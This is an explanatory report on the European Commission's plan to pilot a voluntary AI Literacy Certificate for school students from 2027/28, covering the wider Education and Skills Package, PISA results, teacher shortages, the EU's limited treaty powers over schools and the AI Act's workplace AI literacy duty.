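# The European Commission's plan for an AI literacy certificate for school students

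## What did the Commission announce on 5 November 2026?

The European Commission announced a plan on 5 November 2026 for an AI Literacy Certificate for school students in the European Union. The certificate would show that a student understands artificial intelligence (AI) well enough to use it and to judge what it produces. The Commission wants to start a voluntary pilot for 15-year-olds in the 2027/28 school year.

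The certificate is still mostly a plan. The Commission still has to write the learning outcomes, which set out what a student of a given age should know and be able to do, and the guidance on how to assess them. It will draw on the AILit Framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools, which it published in June 2026 with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries whose work includes comparing their school systems.

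The certificate takes up about half a sentence of a long announcement. The rest of the Commission's Education and Skills Package deals with weak basic skills, digital services for schools, the teacher shortage and vocational training.

### Institutions and terms

The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, manages programmes such as Erasmus+ (which pays for exchanges and school partnerships) and publishes advice. The Council of the EU consists of ministers from the 27 member states. It adopts laws, in most fields together with the European Parliament, and can also adopt recommendations. Member states are responsible for schools, and their national or regional authorities decide what students learn and which exams they sit. The Commission can therefore design a certificate, but must then find countries or schools that want to use it.

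A Council recommendation does not bind governments and needs the member states' approval, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026). The package contains two proposals for Council recommendations, one on basic skills and one on the teaching profession. Both await adoption, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). The Austrian news agency APA says more loosely, in News.at's *EU-Kommission will KI-Infrastruktur in Schulen ausbauen* (2026), that the Council must examine and adopt the whole package. But EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026) lists the certificate separately from both recommendations, among the actions the Commission will take itself. The pilot therefore probably does not have to wait for a vote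 by ministers, though this is inferred from the layout of the announcement.

AI literacy means the knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs to understand, use and judge AI systems. For example, a student who asks a chatbot for essay sources needs to know that it may invent a source (knowledge), be able to look the source up (skill) and be willing to do so (attitude). The AILit Framework covers all three. According to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, it has 19 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it.

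In its case for the package, the Commission repeatedly cites PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. EU statisticians count students who score below Level 2 as underachievers. In the 2025 round, 33.9% of the EU's 15-year-olds fell below that level in mathematics, 31.3% in reading and 25.9% in science. The Commission wants to bring the share under 15%, News.at reported. Leon Koch (2026), in *Education and Skills Package*, an overview for German universities, gives these results as one reason for the package, alongside the growing importance of AI and the need for skilled workers.

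### The wording, and who is the source for what

CDE Almería's *La Comisión impulsa un paquete para mejorar las capacidades básicas* (2026) and an English account by EUbusiness both report that the Commission promised to write "reference" learning outcomes suited to students' age, write assessment guidance, and "pilot an AI Literacy Certificate for learners from the school year 2027/28". The Spanish text, which the European documentation centre at the University of Almería posted on 6 November, is the best guide to the Commission's own words. It has the form of a press release and includes a statement by the Commission's president, and the EUbusiness account matches much of it sentence for sentence.

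The word "reference" means that countries may adopt the outcomes, adapt them or ignore them. "Assessment guidance" is advice on how to find out whether students have reached the outcomes, not a finished test. A pilot is a trial, after which the Commission could change or drop the certificate. Some of the day's coverage made the plan sound more settled than it was. In the summary of its report on the press conference, News.at simply said that the certificate was being introduced.

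This wording doesn't mention the age of 15 or say that the certificate would be voluntary. "Learners" in EU documents can be people of any age, and the Spanish "alumnos" narrows the group to pupils without giving an age. The age comes from the news agency AFP, which supplied Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026). AFP attributed it to "Brussels", without naming an official or a document. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) gave the same age that afternoon, so it is unlikely to be one reporter's mistake. AFP didn't explain the choice, but it might be because students take the PISA tests at 15 or because compulsory schooling ends around that age in many countries.

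The description of the certificate as "voluntary" comes from APA, in News.at's *EU-Kommission plant freiwilligen KI-Führerschein für Schüler* (2026). According to that report, the Commission wants to design the certificate by the next school year, and teachers can then bring it into their lessons. The report does not make fully clear who decides whether to take part. Countries can stay out in any case, since the EU does not run their schools. APA's description suggests that teachers choose, but it does not address whether a student could decline if their teacher opts in.

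Euronews wrote that the certificate would go to "successful" students, which suggests some kind of test that students could fail. The promise of assessment guidance also suggests a test. But "successful" could mean only that a student completed a course, and the wording in EUbusiness is compatible with either reading.

### What von der Leyen and Mînzatu said

Reports from that day quote two politicians. One is Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, who issued a written statement. CDE Almería reproduces it in Spanish, and News.at quotes a few words of it in German. Most of the statement concerns literacy, mathematics, science, digital education and citizenship. On AI, she says that children should get the skills to navigate it safely and that well-trained teachers are essential for this. She does not mention the certificate. Neither outlet reports that she attended the press conference.

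The more specific remarks come from Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president whose portfolio includes education. She told reporters, in AFP's account, that the certificate would help students do four things:

- understand how AI works;
- check what it tells them;
- spot manipulation;
- know when to switch off.

Mînzatu's list of four aims is the closest anyone at the Commission came that day to describing a syllabus, but it is a politician's summary, not a draft of the learning outcomes. It is also narrower than the framework those outcomes are to be based on. Three of the four aims concern protection against errors, manipulation and overuse. Von der Leyen's statement has the same emphasis, as does the phrase "safe and critical" use, which News.at took from the Commission. The list omits two of the framework's four headings, creating things with AI and shaping it. Whoever writes the outcomes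 will have to decide how much of those two to keep. The decision matters to schools because checking a chatbot's answers and building something with AI require different lessons.

AFP also pointed out that the EU is pushing legislation to curb young teenagers' access to social media while encouraging schools to take up AI. Mînzatu denied any contradiction. She said AI could strengthen tutoring and personalised learning, and that such uses had nothing to do with the "addictive algorithms of platforms". Her answer was about AI as a teaching tool, whereas the certificate is about what students know about AI. A government could favour the certificate while keeping AI tools out of its classrooms.

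### The "AI driving licence"

One German-language report by APA called the planned certificate a "KI-Führerschein", or AI driving licence ("KI" stands for "künstliche Intelligenz"). The label may well be the agency's own, because APA put the Commission's phrases in quotation marks but not this word. APA's report on the afternoon press conference used "KI-Kompetenzzertifikat" (AI competence certificate), which is much closer to the English name. Euronews' *EU plant ein KI-Kompetenz-Zertifikat für 15-jährige Schüler ab 2027* (2026) used the same term with an extra hyphen.

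The first name is misleading because a driving licence is a permission, which people legally need in order to drive and which the authorities can take away. Nobody would need the AI Literacy Certificate to use AI. Nothing in the Commission's wording ties access to AI tools to the certificate, in school or outside it, so a 15-year-old who failed the test, or whose school didn't offer it, could still use a chatbot. A swimming badge is a better comparison, because it shows parents and teachers something about what a child can do but isn't required for getting into the water.

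The driving test has a fixed standard that every candidate has to meet. The AI literacy certificate needs one too, but the Commission has not yet written it.

### How the plan came about

The certificate brings together two pieces of work, the framework and the package. The framework changed less between draft and publication than the package did. According to Krisztina Binder's *2030 Roadmap on the future of digital education and skills*, written for the European Parliament, the Commission's 2026 work programme promised a roadmap on digital education for the third quarter of that year. A later plan, the European Commission's *Education Package 2040 Roadmap*, combined digital education with basic skills and teachers, moved the date to the fourth quarter and invited the public to send in evidence. The Commission marked that initiative "without an impact assessment", the formal study of costs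 and effects that it prepares for many of its larger proposals. Malta's digital innovation authority, MDIA, said the feedback would feed into a package due in November 2026, and the package came out that month.

The main dates are these:

- 22 May 2025: the Commission and the OECD launch a draft of the AILit Framework and open consultations on it. The European Commission's *Empowering learners for the age of AI* (2025) credits Code.org, an American non-profit that promotes computing in schools, with supporting the work.
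- 11 May 2026: the Council approves conclusions on teachers and AI. It calls on member states to make sure that teachers can use AI and teach about it, according to EPR's *Council of the EU Calls for Increased AI literacy of Teachers*.
- 18 June 2026: the Commission and the OECD present the final framework at an event in Brussels, which Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools* describes. The European Commission says the same day that an education package will follow later in the year.
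- 3 November 2026: at the request of eight member states, the Commission sets up EDU-EDIC, a consortium that is to supply schools with shared digital and AI services.
- 5 November 2026: the Commission presents the Education and Skills Package and, with it, the plan for the certificate.
- 20 November 2026: the date the Commission set for an education and skills summit, to launch the implementation of the package.
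- School year 2027/28: the pilot is due to begin.

The Commission and the OECD needed almost thirteen months to turn a draft framework into a final one. From the announcement to September 2027, when the school year will have begun in most of the EU, the Commission has about ten months to turn that framework into learning outcomes for particular ages, write the assessment guidance, design the certificate and find schools to try it. Because the pilot is planned "from the school year 2027/28", it would still be on schedule if it opened in the spring of 2028.

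### What the Commission has left open

The wording in EUbusiness and the reports by AFP, APA and Xinhua do not settle any of the following:

- which countries will take part in the pilot, and how many schools and students;
- the format of the test, or whether there will be a test at all rather than, say, a portfolio of work or a teacher's judgement;
- the pass mark, meaning the score at or above which a student gets the certificate;
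- who will issue it: the Commission, a ministry, the school or an outside examining body;
- the budget for the pilot, and which EU programme would supply the money;
- what it will cost schools, in fees, equipment or teachers' time.

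## What else is in the Education and Skills Package?

Most of the package concerns students with weak reading and mathematics skills, and the shortage of teachers. On 8 September 2026, two months before the announcement, the OECD published the results of its 2025 PISA tests. Scores in reading, mathematics and science were the lowest since the tests began, according to *PISA 2025* (2026), a comment by ETUCE, the European federation of education unions.

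### The results behind the package

In the 2022 round, 29.5% of the EU's 15-year-olds were underachievers in mathematics and 26.2% in reading, according to Agence Europe's *‘Education and Training Monitor 2024’, learning about sustainability and basic skills* (2024). By 2025 the shares had risen to 33.9% and 31.3%. The increase was slightly larger in reading (5.1 percentage points) than in mathematics (4.4).

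According to EUbusiness, Mînzatu said when presenting the package that "one in three of our 15-year-olds struggles with reading and mathematics". One in three is a fair rounding for each subject, but PISA counts the subjects separately. The share of students who struggle with both is at most 31.3% and probably a good deal lower.

The EU also has few top performers, meaning students who reach Level 5 or 6 on the PISA scale. The Brussels Times puts their share at 6.8% in mathematics, 6.4% in science and 4.8% in reading, and Xinhua reported that the share has declined. The EU now has about five underachievers for every top performer in mathematics, and more than six in reading.

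The OECD treats Level 2 as the minimum that people need to take a full part in modern life. In reading, students below it often can't pick out the main idea of a text of moderate length. In mathematics, they have trouble working out for themselves what calculation an everyday situation calls for. One of the OECD's examples is converting a price into another currency. Suppose a student in Copenhagen sees shoes for 600 kroner and knows that one euro buys 7.5 kroner. A student at Level 2 should realise without a hint that dividing 600 by 7.5 gives the price in euros, which is 80. A student below Level 2 may be able to do the division when a teacher says so, but struggle to recognise that it is the calculation needed.

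The EU aims to bring the share of underachievers under 15% by 2030, according to a report for Xinhua's Chinese service, *欧盟推出一揽子方案应对教育挑战* (张 and 张, 2026). It kept its 2030 target for basic skills unchanged this year but raised its ambitions in other areas, such as the share of young people with a degree, according to ETUCE's *Future of Funding* (2026).

The 15% target looks out of reach. The share in mathematics would have to fall by more than half, and it has been rising. The next PISA round is in 2029, and the students who will take it are already 12 or 13 years old. Most of the measures in the package start in 2027 at the earliest, which leaves about two years to help children who have already finished, or nearly finished, primary school. In a text on European cooperation in education, the Council of the EU (2026) named basic skills as an area with "limited progress or even a decrease".

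### The measures for schools

The table shows what each party would need to do, according to EUbusiness and The Brussels Times. None of these measures is binding on governments or schools.

| Measure | Who would act | Start | EU money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council recommendation on basic skills | Ministers adopt it, governments carry it out | No date given | None mentioned |
| European School Alliances | Schools and school authorities from different countries | 2027 | Erasmus+ |
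| Network of Advisory and Support Services | National and regional services that help schools | 2027 | Erasmus+, for 30 regional services |
| Council recommendation on teachers (EU Teachers Agenda) | Ministers adopt it, governments carry it out | No date given | None mentioned |
| Teacher Academies 2.0 | Teacher trainers | 2027 | EU support, amount not given |
| Vocational training strategy | Training providers and companies | 2027 to 2028 | Erasmus+ |
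| AI literacy outcomes and certificate | The Commission, then willing schools | 2027/28 | None mentioned |

Erasmus+ is the package's main source of money. Its 2027 call, which opened in November, is the first to support the package and has a budget of more than €5.3 billion, according to the European Commission's *Over €5.3 billion for wider opportunities under Erasmus+ 2027 call*. That budget also has to pay for exchanges, youth work and sport, with an estimated 1.6 million people taking part, and the Commission has not said how much of it will go to the new measures. The call mentions AI for learning as one of the things it will support, but it is unclear whether that includes the certificate.

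The proposed recommendation on basic skills is the broadest of the measures. In it, the Commission asks governments to direct reforms and investment at reading, mathematics and science, give schools and teachers the autonomy to act, rely more on evidence-based methods, and improve support for individual schools. Few education ministers would disagree with these aims, but public accounts of the proposal give no sums or deadlines that would help show whether it would lead ministers to do anything they weren't already going to do.

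In the European School Alliances, schools and school authorities from different countries would work together for several years to improve students' results in at least one basic skill. Each alliance would need a plan with measurable improvements. A school with weak readers in Portugal could, for instance, work with one in Estonia and track the same reading scores. The Commission aims to reach 100 alliances a year in the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

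The Commission hasn't said how many schools an alliance would have, but with ten in each, 100 alliances would bring in 1,000 schools a year, and France alone has more than 50,000. The alliances can't change the EU's averages much by themselves, but they could be valuable for showing which methods work. A measurable plan would help with that, but a school's scores can rise for many reasons, so someone would also have to compare the schools in an alliance with similar schools outside it.

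The package is largely the next stage of a plan that the European Commission set out in a 2025 factsheet. The Commission planned to pilot the first alliances through Erasmus+ in 2026. It also listed an agenda for teachers, a mentoring scheme for those early in their careers, and a pilot of AI systems that adapt lessons in basic skills to each student.

The Network of Advisory and Support Services would help schools with leadership, well-being, cooperation with parents, and preparing for digital tools and AI. It would connect services that countries already have and add 30 regional ones. That is little more than one per member state, so most schools will still depend on whatever their region offers.

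### The teacher shortage

Improving mathematics results requires mathematics teachers, and many schools can't find them. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026), dated 24 November, lists teachers among the occupations with widespread shortages in 2025, alongside IT specialists, civil engineers, welders and plumbers. According to ETUCE, only 28.8% of students in OECD countries attend a school that reports no shortage of teachers. That figure includes countries outside Europe and doesn't distinguish schools that lack one physics teacher from schools that lack a fifth of their staff.

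Mathematics and science are among the subjects hit hardest by teacher shortages. In its Union of Skills plan, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)90* (2025), the Commission linked falling basic skills to a lack of specialist teachers in those two subjects. According to the November document, regions with shrinking populations are more prone to labour shortages in general. It gives no separate figures for schools, but they are probably affected too, since young teachers have the same reasons to leave these regions as other young workers.

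Pay is part of the explanation. A Commission report on education spending, summarised in ETUCE's *New European Commission report confirms* (2026), found that the official starting salary of a lower secondary teacher is on average 58% of what workers with comparable qualifications earn, and 89% at the top of the salary scale. The 58% figure probably overstates the gap for beginners, because the comparison appears to be with all similarly qualified workers, many of whom have decades of experience. The 89% figure doesn't have this problem, and it still puts the best-paid teachers 11% behind.

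Pay isn't the only thing that affects whether teachers stay. The Commission's report found that stress at work substantially reduced their willingness to stay, while a supportive workplace and professional recognition made them more committed. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 76.5% of teachers said they would choose the job again, which is still a high share but down from 79.2% in 2018. The fall was most noticeable among experienced teachers. The rest won't necessarily quit, but losing many of them would worsen the existing staff shortage.

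The Commission's answer is the EU Teachers Agenda, the second of the two proposed Council recommendations. In it, the Commission asks governments to make teachers' careers and working conditions more attractive, improve their initial training and professional development, and give them a say in how they use AI. The Commission can't raise salaries itself, because national and regional governments pay teachers. In 2024, education took up 9.7% of public spending in the EU, a smaller share than before the pandemic. At the presentation, Mînzatu said that education should be central to member states' economic strategies and budget decisions, according to Κωστάκη's *Μινζάτου* (2026), a Cyprus News Agency report.

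The EU can pay for training. The existing Teacher Academies, supported by Erasmus+, are partnerships between teacher-training institutions in different countries. From 2027, a new version, Teacher Academies 2.0, will concentrate on new teachers and school leaders. There is a case for both groups, since new teachers have the most to learn and a good head can make a school a less stressful place to work. But the academies will do little directly for experienced teachers, whose enthusiasm has dropped most.

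### Vocational training

The fourth part of the package is a strategy for vocational education and training for 2026 to 2030. It has little to do with the certificate but responds to the same shortage of skilled workers, since most occupations with widespread shortages require a mid-level vocational qualification. From 2027, the Commission wants to try out a "European Sectoral Training Accelerator", a set of short training modules that industry would help write and vocational schools could add to their national programmes. From 2028, companies and vocational schools would set up training centres together. A "mobility marketplace" would help apprentices find placements abroad. According to Xinhua, the strategy would support training in energy, manufacturing, healthcare and construction.

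### How unions and ministers responded

In September, before the package came out, the union body ETUCE asked the Commission to put teachers at its centre and warned against "quick fixes, increased testing or pressure on schools". It got at least part of what it wanted, since one of the two recommendations is entirely about teachers. On 18 November, at an event of the Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament, Mînzatu described the Teachers Agenda as a key pillar of the package and said that education could not improve without empowering teachers. On the day of the announcement she had also called for more respect and better working conditions for them, according to Gaveas's HuffPost Greece report *Κομισιόν* (2026).

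Jelmer Evers, ETUCE's European director, spoke at the same event. According to ETUCE (2026), Evers wanted stronger recognition of teaching as a profession, investment in schools and staff, and more involvement of teachers in making policy. In the OECD's survey, only 18% of teachers in the EU felt that they could influence education policy in their country. Under the package, the Commission will encourage governments to invite teachers' representatives to the High-Level Group on Education and Training, where officials from the member states discuss school policy. Governments may decline, and a seat in the group would not in itself give teachers a say over matters such as the timetable in their own schools.

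The unions find the focus on basic skills harder to accept. Evers criticised it in 2025, when the Commission presented the Union of Skills, its broader skills strategy. In ETUCE's *Union of Skills*, Evers argued that countries that concentrated too narrowly on basic skills ended up with a narrower curriculum, less freedom for teachers and worse results in international tests. If a school has to show measurable progress in reading, the easiest way to make time for extra reading lessons is to take it from music, history or art.

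The Commission's *Action Plan on Basic Skills* (2025) counts reading, mathematics, science, digital skills and citizenship as basic skills, and von der Leyen named all five when presenting the package. A school alliance could in principle choose citizenship. But the PISA figures the Commission cites cover only the first three, and so does the 15% target as the press reported it. Schools and ministries tend to work on what will appear in the next set of results, so the wide definition may not protect the other subjects very well.

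Education ministers will vote on the two recommendations. They had already discussed basic skills in May, on the basis of the Council of the EU's *Basic skills and the European Education Area* (2026). Two weeks after the Commission's announcement, they approved conclusions on AI skills. In the Council's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026), they stressed that people of all ages need the skills to deal with AI critically and responsibly. They also urged governments to use existing EU frameworks when updating curricula, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026).

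That is encouraging for the certificate, because ministers presumably had something like the AILit Framework in mind. But it is weak evidence of their view of the package. Council conclusions usually take weeks or months to negotiate, so national officials had probably settled most of the text before 5 November.

### Where the certificate fits in

EUbusiness describes about a dozen measures in the package, including three digital ones: EDU-EDIC, the consortium for shared digital services; the Healthy Screens Pledge, which would offer families and schools advice on screen time and online safety; and the work on AI literacy, which includes the certificate.

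The certificate attracted more headlines than its small part in the package would justify. The Commission's document of 24 November sums up the package in one sentence, which lists basic skills, the teaching profession, vocational training and the capacity to "deploy and govern" education that uses digital tools and AI. The last item is about running schools with AI, and the sentence doesn't mention teaching students to understand AI. One sentence in a document about the labour market can't show what the Commission's priorities are, but it fits with everything else about the package. The rest of it could go ahead if the certificate pilot ran late or failed.

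### Does AI literacy take time away from reading and mathematics?

A school week has a fixed number of lessons, so one might object that if a third of students can't read or calculate well enough, schools should spend every spare lesson on those skills and teach about chatbots later.

The strength of this objection depends on which subjects lose lessons. The Commission hasn't said how long preparing for the certificate would take. If it took 20 lessons, that would be less than 2% of the roughly 1,100 that a class with 30 lessons a week has in a school year. But if all 20 came from mathematics, a class with four mathematics lessons a week would lose about one in seven of them over the year, which would not be worth it for a student who is already below Level 2.

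The usual reply is that the two aims support each other, because students need to read well to judge what an AI system tells them. They surely do need to read well for this. For example, a student might ask a chatbot to summarise a newspaper article which says that the town will close the local swimming pool unless it finds more money by the summer. If the chatbot answers that the town has decided to close the pool, the student has to go back to the article, find the right sentence and notice the word "unless" to catch the mistake. Many of the 31.3% who fall below Level 2 in reading would miss it, however many lessons they had taken on how language models work.

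But this is an argument for teaching reading first at least as much as for AI literacy. It also suggests that if the standard includes checking a chatbot's answers, good readers will meet it more easily, and the students most likely to believe a wrong answer will not get the certificate. Some parts of AI literacy depend less on reading. A weak reader can learn that chatbots invent sources, or that it is unwise to rely on one for the dose of a medicine. Mînzatu's fourth aim, knowing when to switch off, hardly involves reading.

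The labour market is not a strong reason to hurry either. The Commission estimates in the November document that around 60% of the workforce will need AI skills by 2027, but students who join the pilot at 15 will have only just started the certificate by then, and most will not look for a full-time job for several years. The better reason to start at 15 is that students already have chatbots on their phones and will use them for homework whether or not anyone teaches them how.

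The objection is strongest against a separate AI course, and much weaker if teachers use AI in lessons they would give anyway. The swimming pool exercise is a reading lesson. A mathematics teacher could ask a class to find the error in a chatbot's currency conversion, which would give practice in the skill that students below Level 2 lack. But such lessons take time to prepare, and teachers are already in short supply. The learning outcomes will determine whether these lessons are enough for the certificate. If students must know how developers train a model, for example, a language teacher will struggle to fit that into a lesson on newspaper articles, and schools will need extra hours.

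## Why can the EU offer a certificate but not require one?

When the member states signed the EU's treaties, they kept control of what schools teach and gave the EU only a supporting role. The EU can therefore offer a certificate but cannot require schools to add it to their timetables. Only the member states can give schools extra hours for AI literacy.

### What the treaty allows

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out what the EU may do in each field. Only the EU can make law on trade with the rest of the world, while it shares lawmaking power with the member states on environmental policy. It has less power over education and vocational training, which fall under Article 6 along with culture and tourism. There the EU may only "support, coordinate or supplement" what national governments do.

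Article 165 applies this to schools. The EU is to help improve education "while fully respecting the responsibility of the Member States for the content of teaching" and for how they organise their school systems. A list of what a 15-year-old should know about AI is teaching content.

Article 165 gives the EU two tools. The European Parliament and the Council can adopt "incentive measures", which in practice means funding programmes such as Erasmus+, and the Council can adopt recommendations proposed by the Commission. The incentive measures must exclude "any harmonisation of the laws and regulations of the Member States". Harmonising laws means replacing different national rules with a common one, so an EU law requiring every 15-year-old to sit the same AI test would count as harmonisation. Even if all 27 education ministers wanted such a test, they couldn't use Article 165 to impose it,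 and each would have to introduce it in their own country.

Article 166 has the same limit for vocational training. This matters for the certificate because in some countries, such as Austria, many 15-year-olds already attend vocational schools.

Article 292 gives the Council its general power to adopt recommendations. Under Article 288 they have "no binding force", so the Commission can't take a government to court for ignoring one.

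A government that runs its own schools can require students to study AI. China's education ministry told schools in May 2025 to build AI into primary and secondary education, and Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million students in compulsory courses, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. Many national governments in the EU could do something similar.

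### Which parts of the package need the ministers' approval?

When the European Commission invited the public to comment on its plans in July 2026, it named the legal forms they would probably take. Those plans did not yet include the vocational strategy.

| Part of the package | Legal form | Who adopts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall plan | Communication | The Commission | Nobody |
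| Basic skills | Council recommendation | Ministers | Nobody |
| EU Teachers Agenda | Council recommendation | Ministers | Nobody |
| EDU-EDIC | Commission decision | The Commission | The countries that join |

A Communication is a policy paper in which the Commission sets out its views and intentions. Ministers can comment on it, but they do not adopt it. News.at's report that the whole package needs the Council's approval was therefore too broad. The Commission had already set up EDU-EDIC when that report appeared.

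The July document doesn't mention a certificate. It mentions AI literacy in the part on digital education, where the Commission promised "capacity building and practical resources" based on the AILit Framework. The two proposed recommendations are in the other parts, on basic skills and on teachers. This strengthens the case that the pilot is the Commission's own action and needs no Council vote, although the Commission has not said so outright.

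Governments may still have some say over the money. If Erasmus+ pays for the pilot, national officials will vote on it as part of the programme's annual work plan.

The Commission has little time before the 2027/28 school year, and skipping a vote saves months of negotiation. But it also means that no minister has promised anything. If the Council had adopted a recommendation on the certificate, the Commission could at least have reminded governments of it.

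The European Commission also said in July that it would not carry out an impact assessment, since the package would create no binding commitments and its effects would depend on what the member states did with it. That argument is fair for a recommendation on teachers' careers but less convincing for the certificate, because a voluntary scheme still takes up lessons and teachers' time in the schools that join. A ministry deciding whether to take part would want an estimate of both, and may have to wait for the pilot to get one.

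The Commission had more legal options for teachers than for the content of lessons, where it could not propose binding standards. For teachers, it also cited Article 153, which covers working conditions and equal treatment of men and women at work. The EU can pass directives that set binding minimum standards for working conditions, though not for pay, but the Commission chose a recommendation instead.

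### How could a student in Germany get the certificate?

Germany has 16 federal states, called Länder (singular: Land), and each has its own school law, education ministry and curricula. Suppose that a 15-year-old at a public school in Cologne, in the Land of North Rhine-Westphalia, wants the certificate. Several bodies would have a part in this:

1. The Commission writes the learning outcomes and the assessment guidance, and invites ministries or schools to join the pilot. It hasn't said which of the two.
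2. The federal government in Berlin can spread the word and perhaps contribute money. It can't tell a school in Cologne what to teach.
3. The 16 education ministers can agree on a common approach in their standing conference, the Kultusministerkonferenz. They don't have to, and what they agree there takes effect only when each Land carries it out.
4. The education ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia decides whether schools may use lesson time for the certificate, in which subject, and whether the result may appear on a school report.
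5. The school decides whether to join. The head and the teachers would have to want it, and probably also the school conference, where parents and students have seats. The city, which pays for school equipment, may have to provide computers.
6. The student takes the assessment, if there is one, and receives the certificate from whichever body the Commission has chosen to issue it.

The fourth step matters most. If the ministry said no, the school might still offer the certificate as an afternoon activity, as German schools do when they prepare students for the DELF, a French language diploma. But this would mostly attract students who are already interested in AI. Meanwhile, a student in neighbouring Lower Saxony could get the certificate in an ordinary lesson if that state's ministry had said yes.

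In France, one national ministry sets the curriculum. The minister has to consult advisory councils, but could then introduce the certificate in every public school with a single decision. The minister could even make it compulsory for French students. That obligation would come entirely from French law, because the certificate is voluntary under EU law.

Having one ministry can be a disadvantage. If the French minister refused, public schools in France probably couldn't take part, at least during lessons, whereas in Germany one willing Land could join without waiting for the other 15. A pilot needs only a modest number of schools, so the German system may not be a great obstacle in 2027, but it would become one if the Commission later wanted the certificate to mean the same thing everywhere.

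### How the EU influences schools without making law

Funding is the EU's most direct way to encourage schools to take part. A school that joins an Erasmus+ project accepts its conditions, and the Commission could run the pilot the same way, for example by paying for teacher training in return for data on students' results. In July the Commission also mentioned the European Social Fund Plus, which supports employment, training and social inclusion through programmes managed by national and regional authorities. A region might use the fund to train teachers in AI literacy.

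Governments also agree on common targets, such as the one for underachievers. These are averages for the whole EU, and a country that misses them breaks no rule. The Council of the EU's *Council Resolution on the second cycle of the strategic framework* (2026) summarises the Commission's evaluation of this system, which found that shared targets had helped to bring governments together. There was real progress on some of them, and fewer young people now leave school early, for example. But the evaluation also noted a "lack of systematic evidence of national reforms as a follow-up to EU initiatives". The EU therefore can't easily tell whether early school leaving fell largely because of the targets or for national reasons.

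The new and updated targets that the Commission mentioned in July concern early school leaving, top performers and equity, not AI. But ministers agreed in their June resolution that digital education should cover knowledge of AI and its responsible use, so the certificate is at least consistent with what they have endorsed.

Published comparisons can move governments more than targets do. After Germany did badly in the first PISA tests, whose results came out in December 2001, the Länder agreed within about two years on common standards for several main subjects. They had guarded their independence in school matters for decades, and neither the EU nor the OECD could have ordered them to agree. Such pressure depends on having results to compare, and the first broad comparison of AI literacy will probably come from the PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy assessment, well after the pilot has begun.

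The EU also makes recommendations to individual countries each year. In a cycle called the European Semester, the Commission examines each country's economy and proposes reforms, which the Council adopts as recommendations. Skills have had a larger place in this cycle since March 2026, when ministers adopted the first EU-wide recommendation on "human capital". According to the Commission's draft of the second, dated 24 November, the EU-wide text names problems that many countries share. The Commission then examines those problems in its reports on the countries where they are relevant, and may turn them into recommendations to particular governments.

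AI is one of the main subjects of the November draft, including its possible effect on entry-level jobs, so a government could receive a recommendation to improve AI skills. A recommendation to adopt this certificate seems very unlikely, because the draft restates that member states are responsible for the content of teaching. Governments have also long carried out country recommendations only in part. They took the recommendations more seriously when payments from the EU's pandemic recovery fund depended partly on reforms that addressed them, but no such money is attached to the certificate.

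### What did ministers ask for on 19 November?

Two weeks after the Commission's announcement, education ministers approved conclusions on AI skills. These conclusions are a political statement and rank even below a recommendation, which is one of the legal acts listed in Article 288.

Most of the requests are to member states. Ministers want governments to use EU frameworks when they revise assessment methods as well as curricula, according to EUbusiness' *EU calls on states to equip citizens for the age of AI* (2026). This request would help the certificate most, because a country that already tests AI literacy along the lines of the AILit Framework could easily add the certificate. Ministers also called for AI literacy training for new and experienced teachers, up-to-date courses at universities and vocational schools, and care that AI in education does not widen inequalities.

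The ministers asked the Commission to strengthen cooperation between countries, collect more data and develop AI literacy frameworks for education beyond primary and secondary school. The last request suggests that they are comfortable with the Commission writing such frameworks. Neither EUbusiness nor The Brussels Times reports that the ministers asked for a certificate or commented on the planned one.

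The timing may explain this silence. A cover note to the Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on teachers in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) shows that all delegations had agreed on the text of the May conclusions on teachers by 24 April. Ministers approved it 17 days later. On the same timetable, officials would have finished the November text around 2 November, before the Commission presented the certificate.

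### Why do companies have an AI literacy duty?

The EU has one binding rule on AI literacy, but it concerns people at work. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies to providers of AI systems (those who develop them or have them developed, and put them on the market) and to deployers (organisations that use them).

From February 2025, these organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Parliament and the Council softened this in July 2026. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July and took effect three days later. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their employees and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems for them. In choosing the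 measures, they have to consider:

- what these people already know, including their experience, education and training;
- the context in which they will use the systems;
- the people on whom they will use them.

Under a new sentence, organisations do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contains the full text. In two further paragraphs, lawmakers told the Commission and the member states to help organisations with this duty. They also told the European AI Board, where the member states have seats, to recommend common objectives.

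In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers explained that they made the amendment because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. They based it on Article 114 of the treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for its single market. Companies sell AI systems across borders, and different national rules would make this harder. That reasoning does not extend to school curricula, which are not sold across borders.

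The duty in Article 4 does not cover students, although the Act's definition of AI literacy extends to "affected persons", such as a student whose essay an AI system marks. The duty covers only staff and others who use AI on an organisation's behalf. A school that uses AI tools is a deployer, so it has to support its teachers' AI literacy, but a student who uses the same tools to learn French is presumably not acting on the school's behalf.

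The Bundesnetzagentur says employers don't need certificates to comply. In August, Interface advised policymakers not to introduce one for workplaces until there was a validated way of measuring AI literacy, because an early certificate could turn into "a box-ticking exercise" and encourage untested courses. The same could happen in schools, where the Commission plans to have the certificate and the assessment guidance ready at about the same time.

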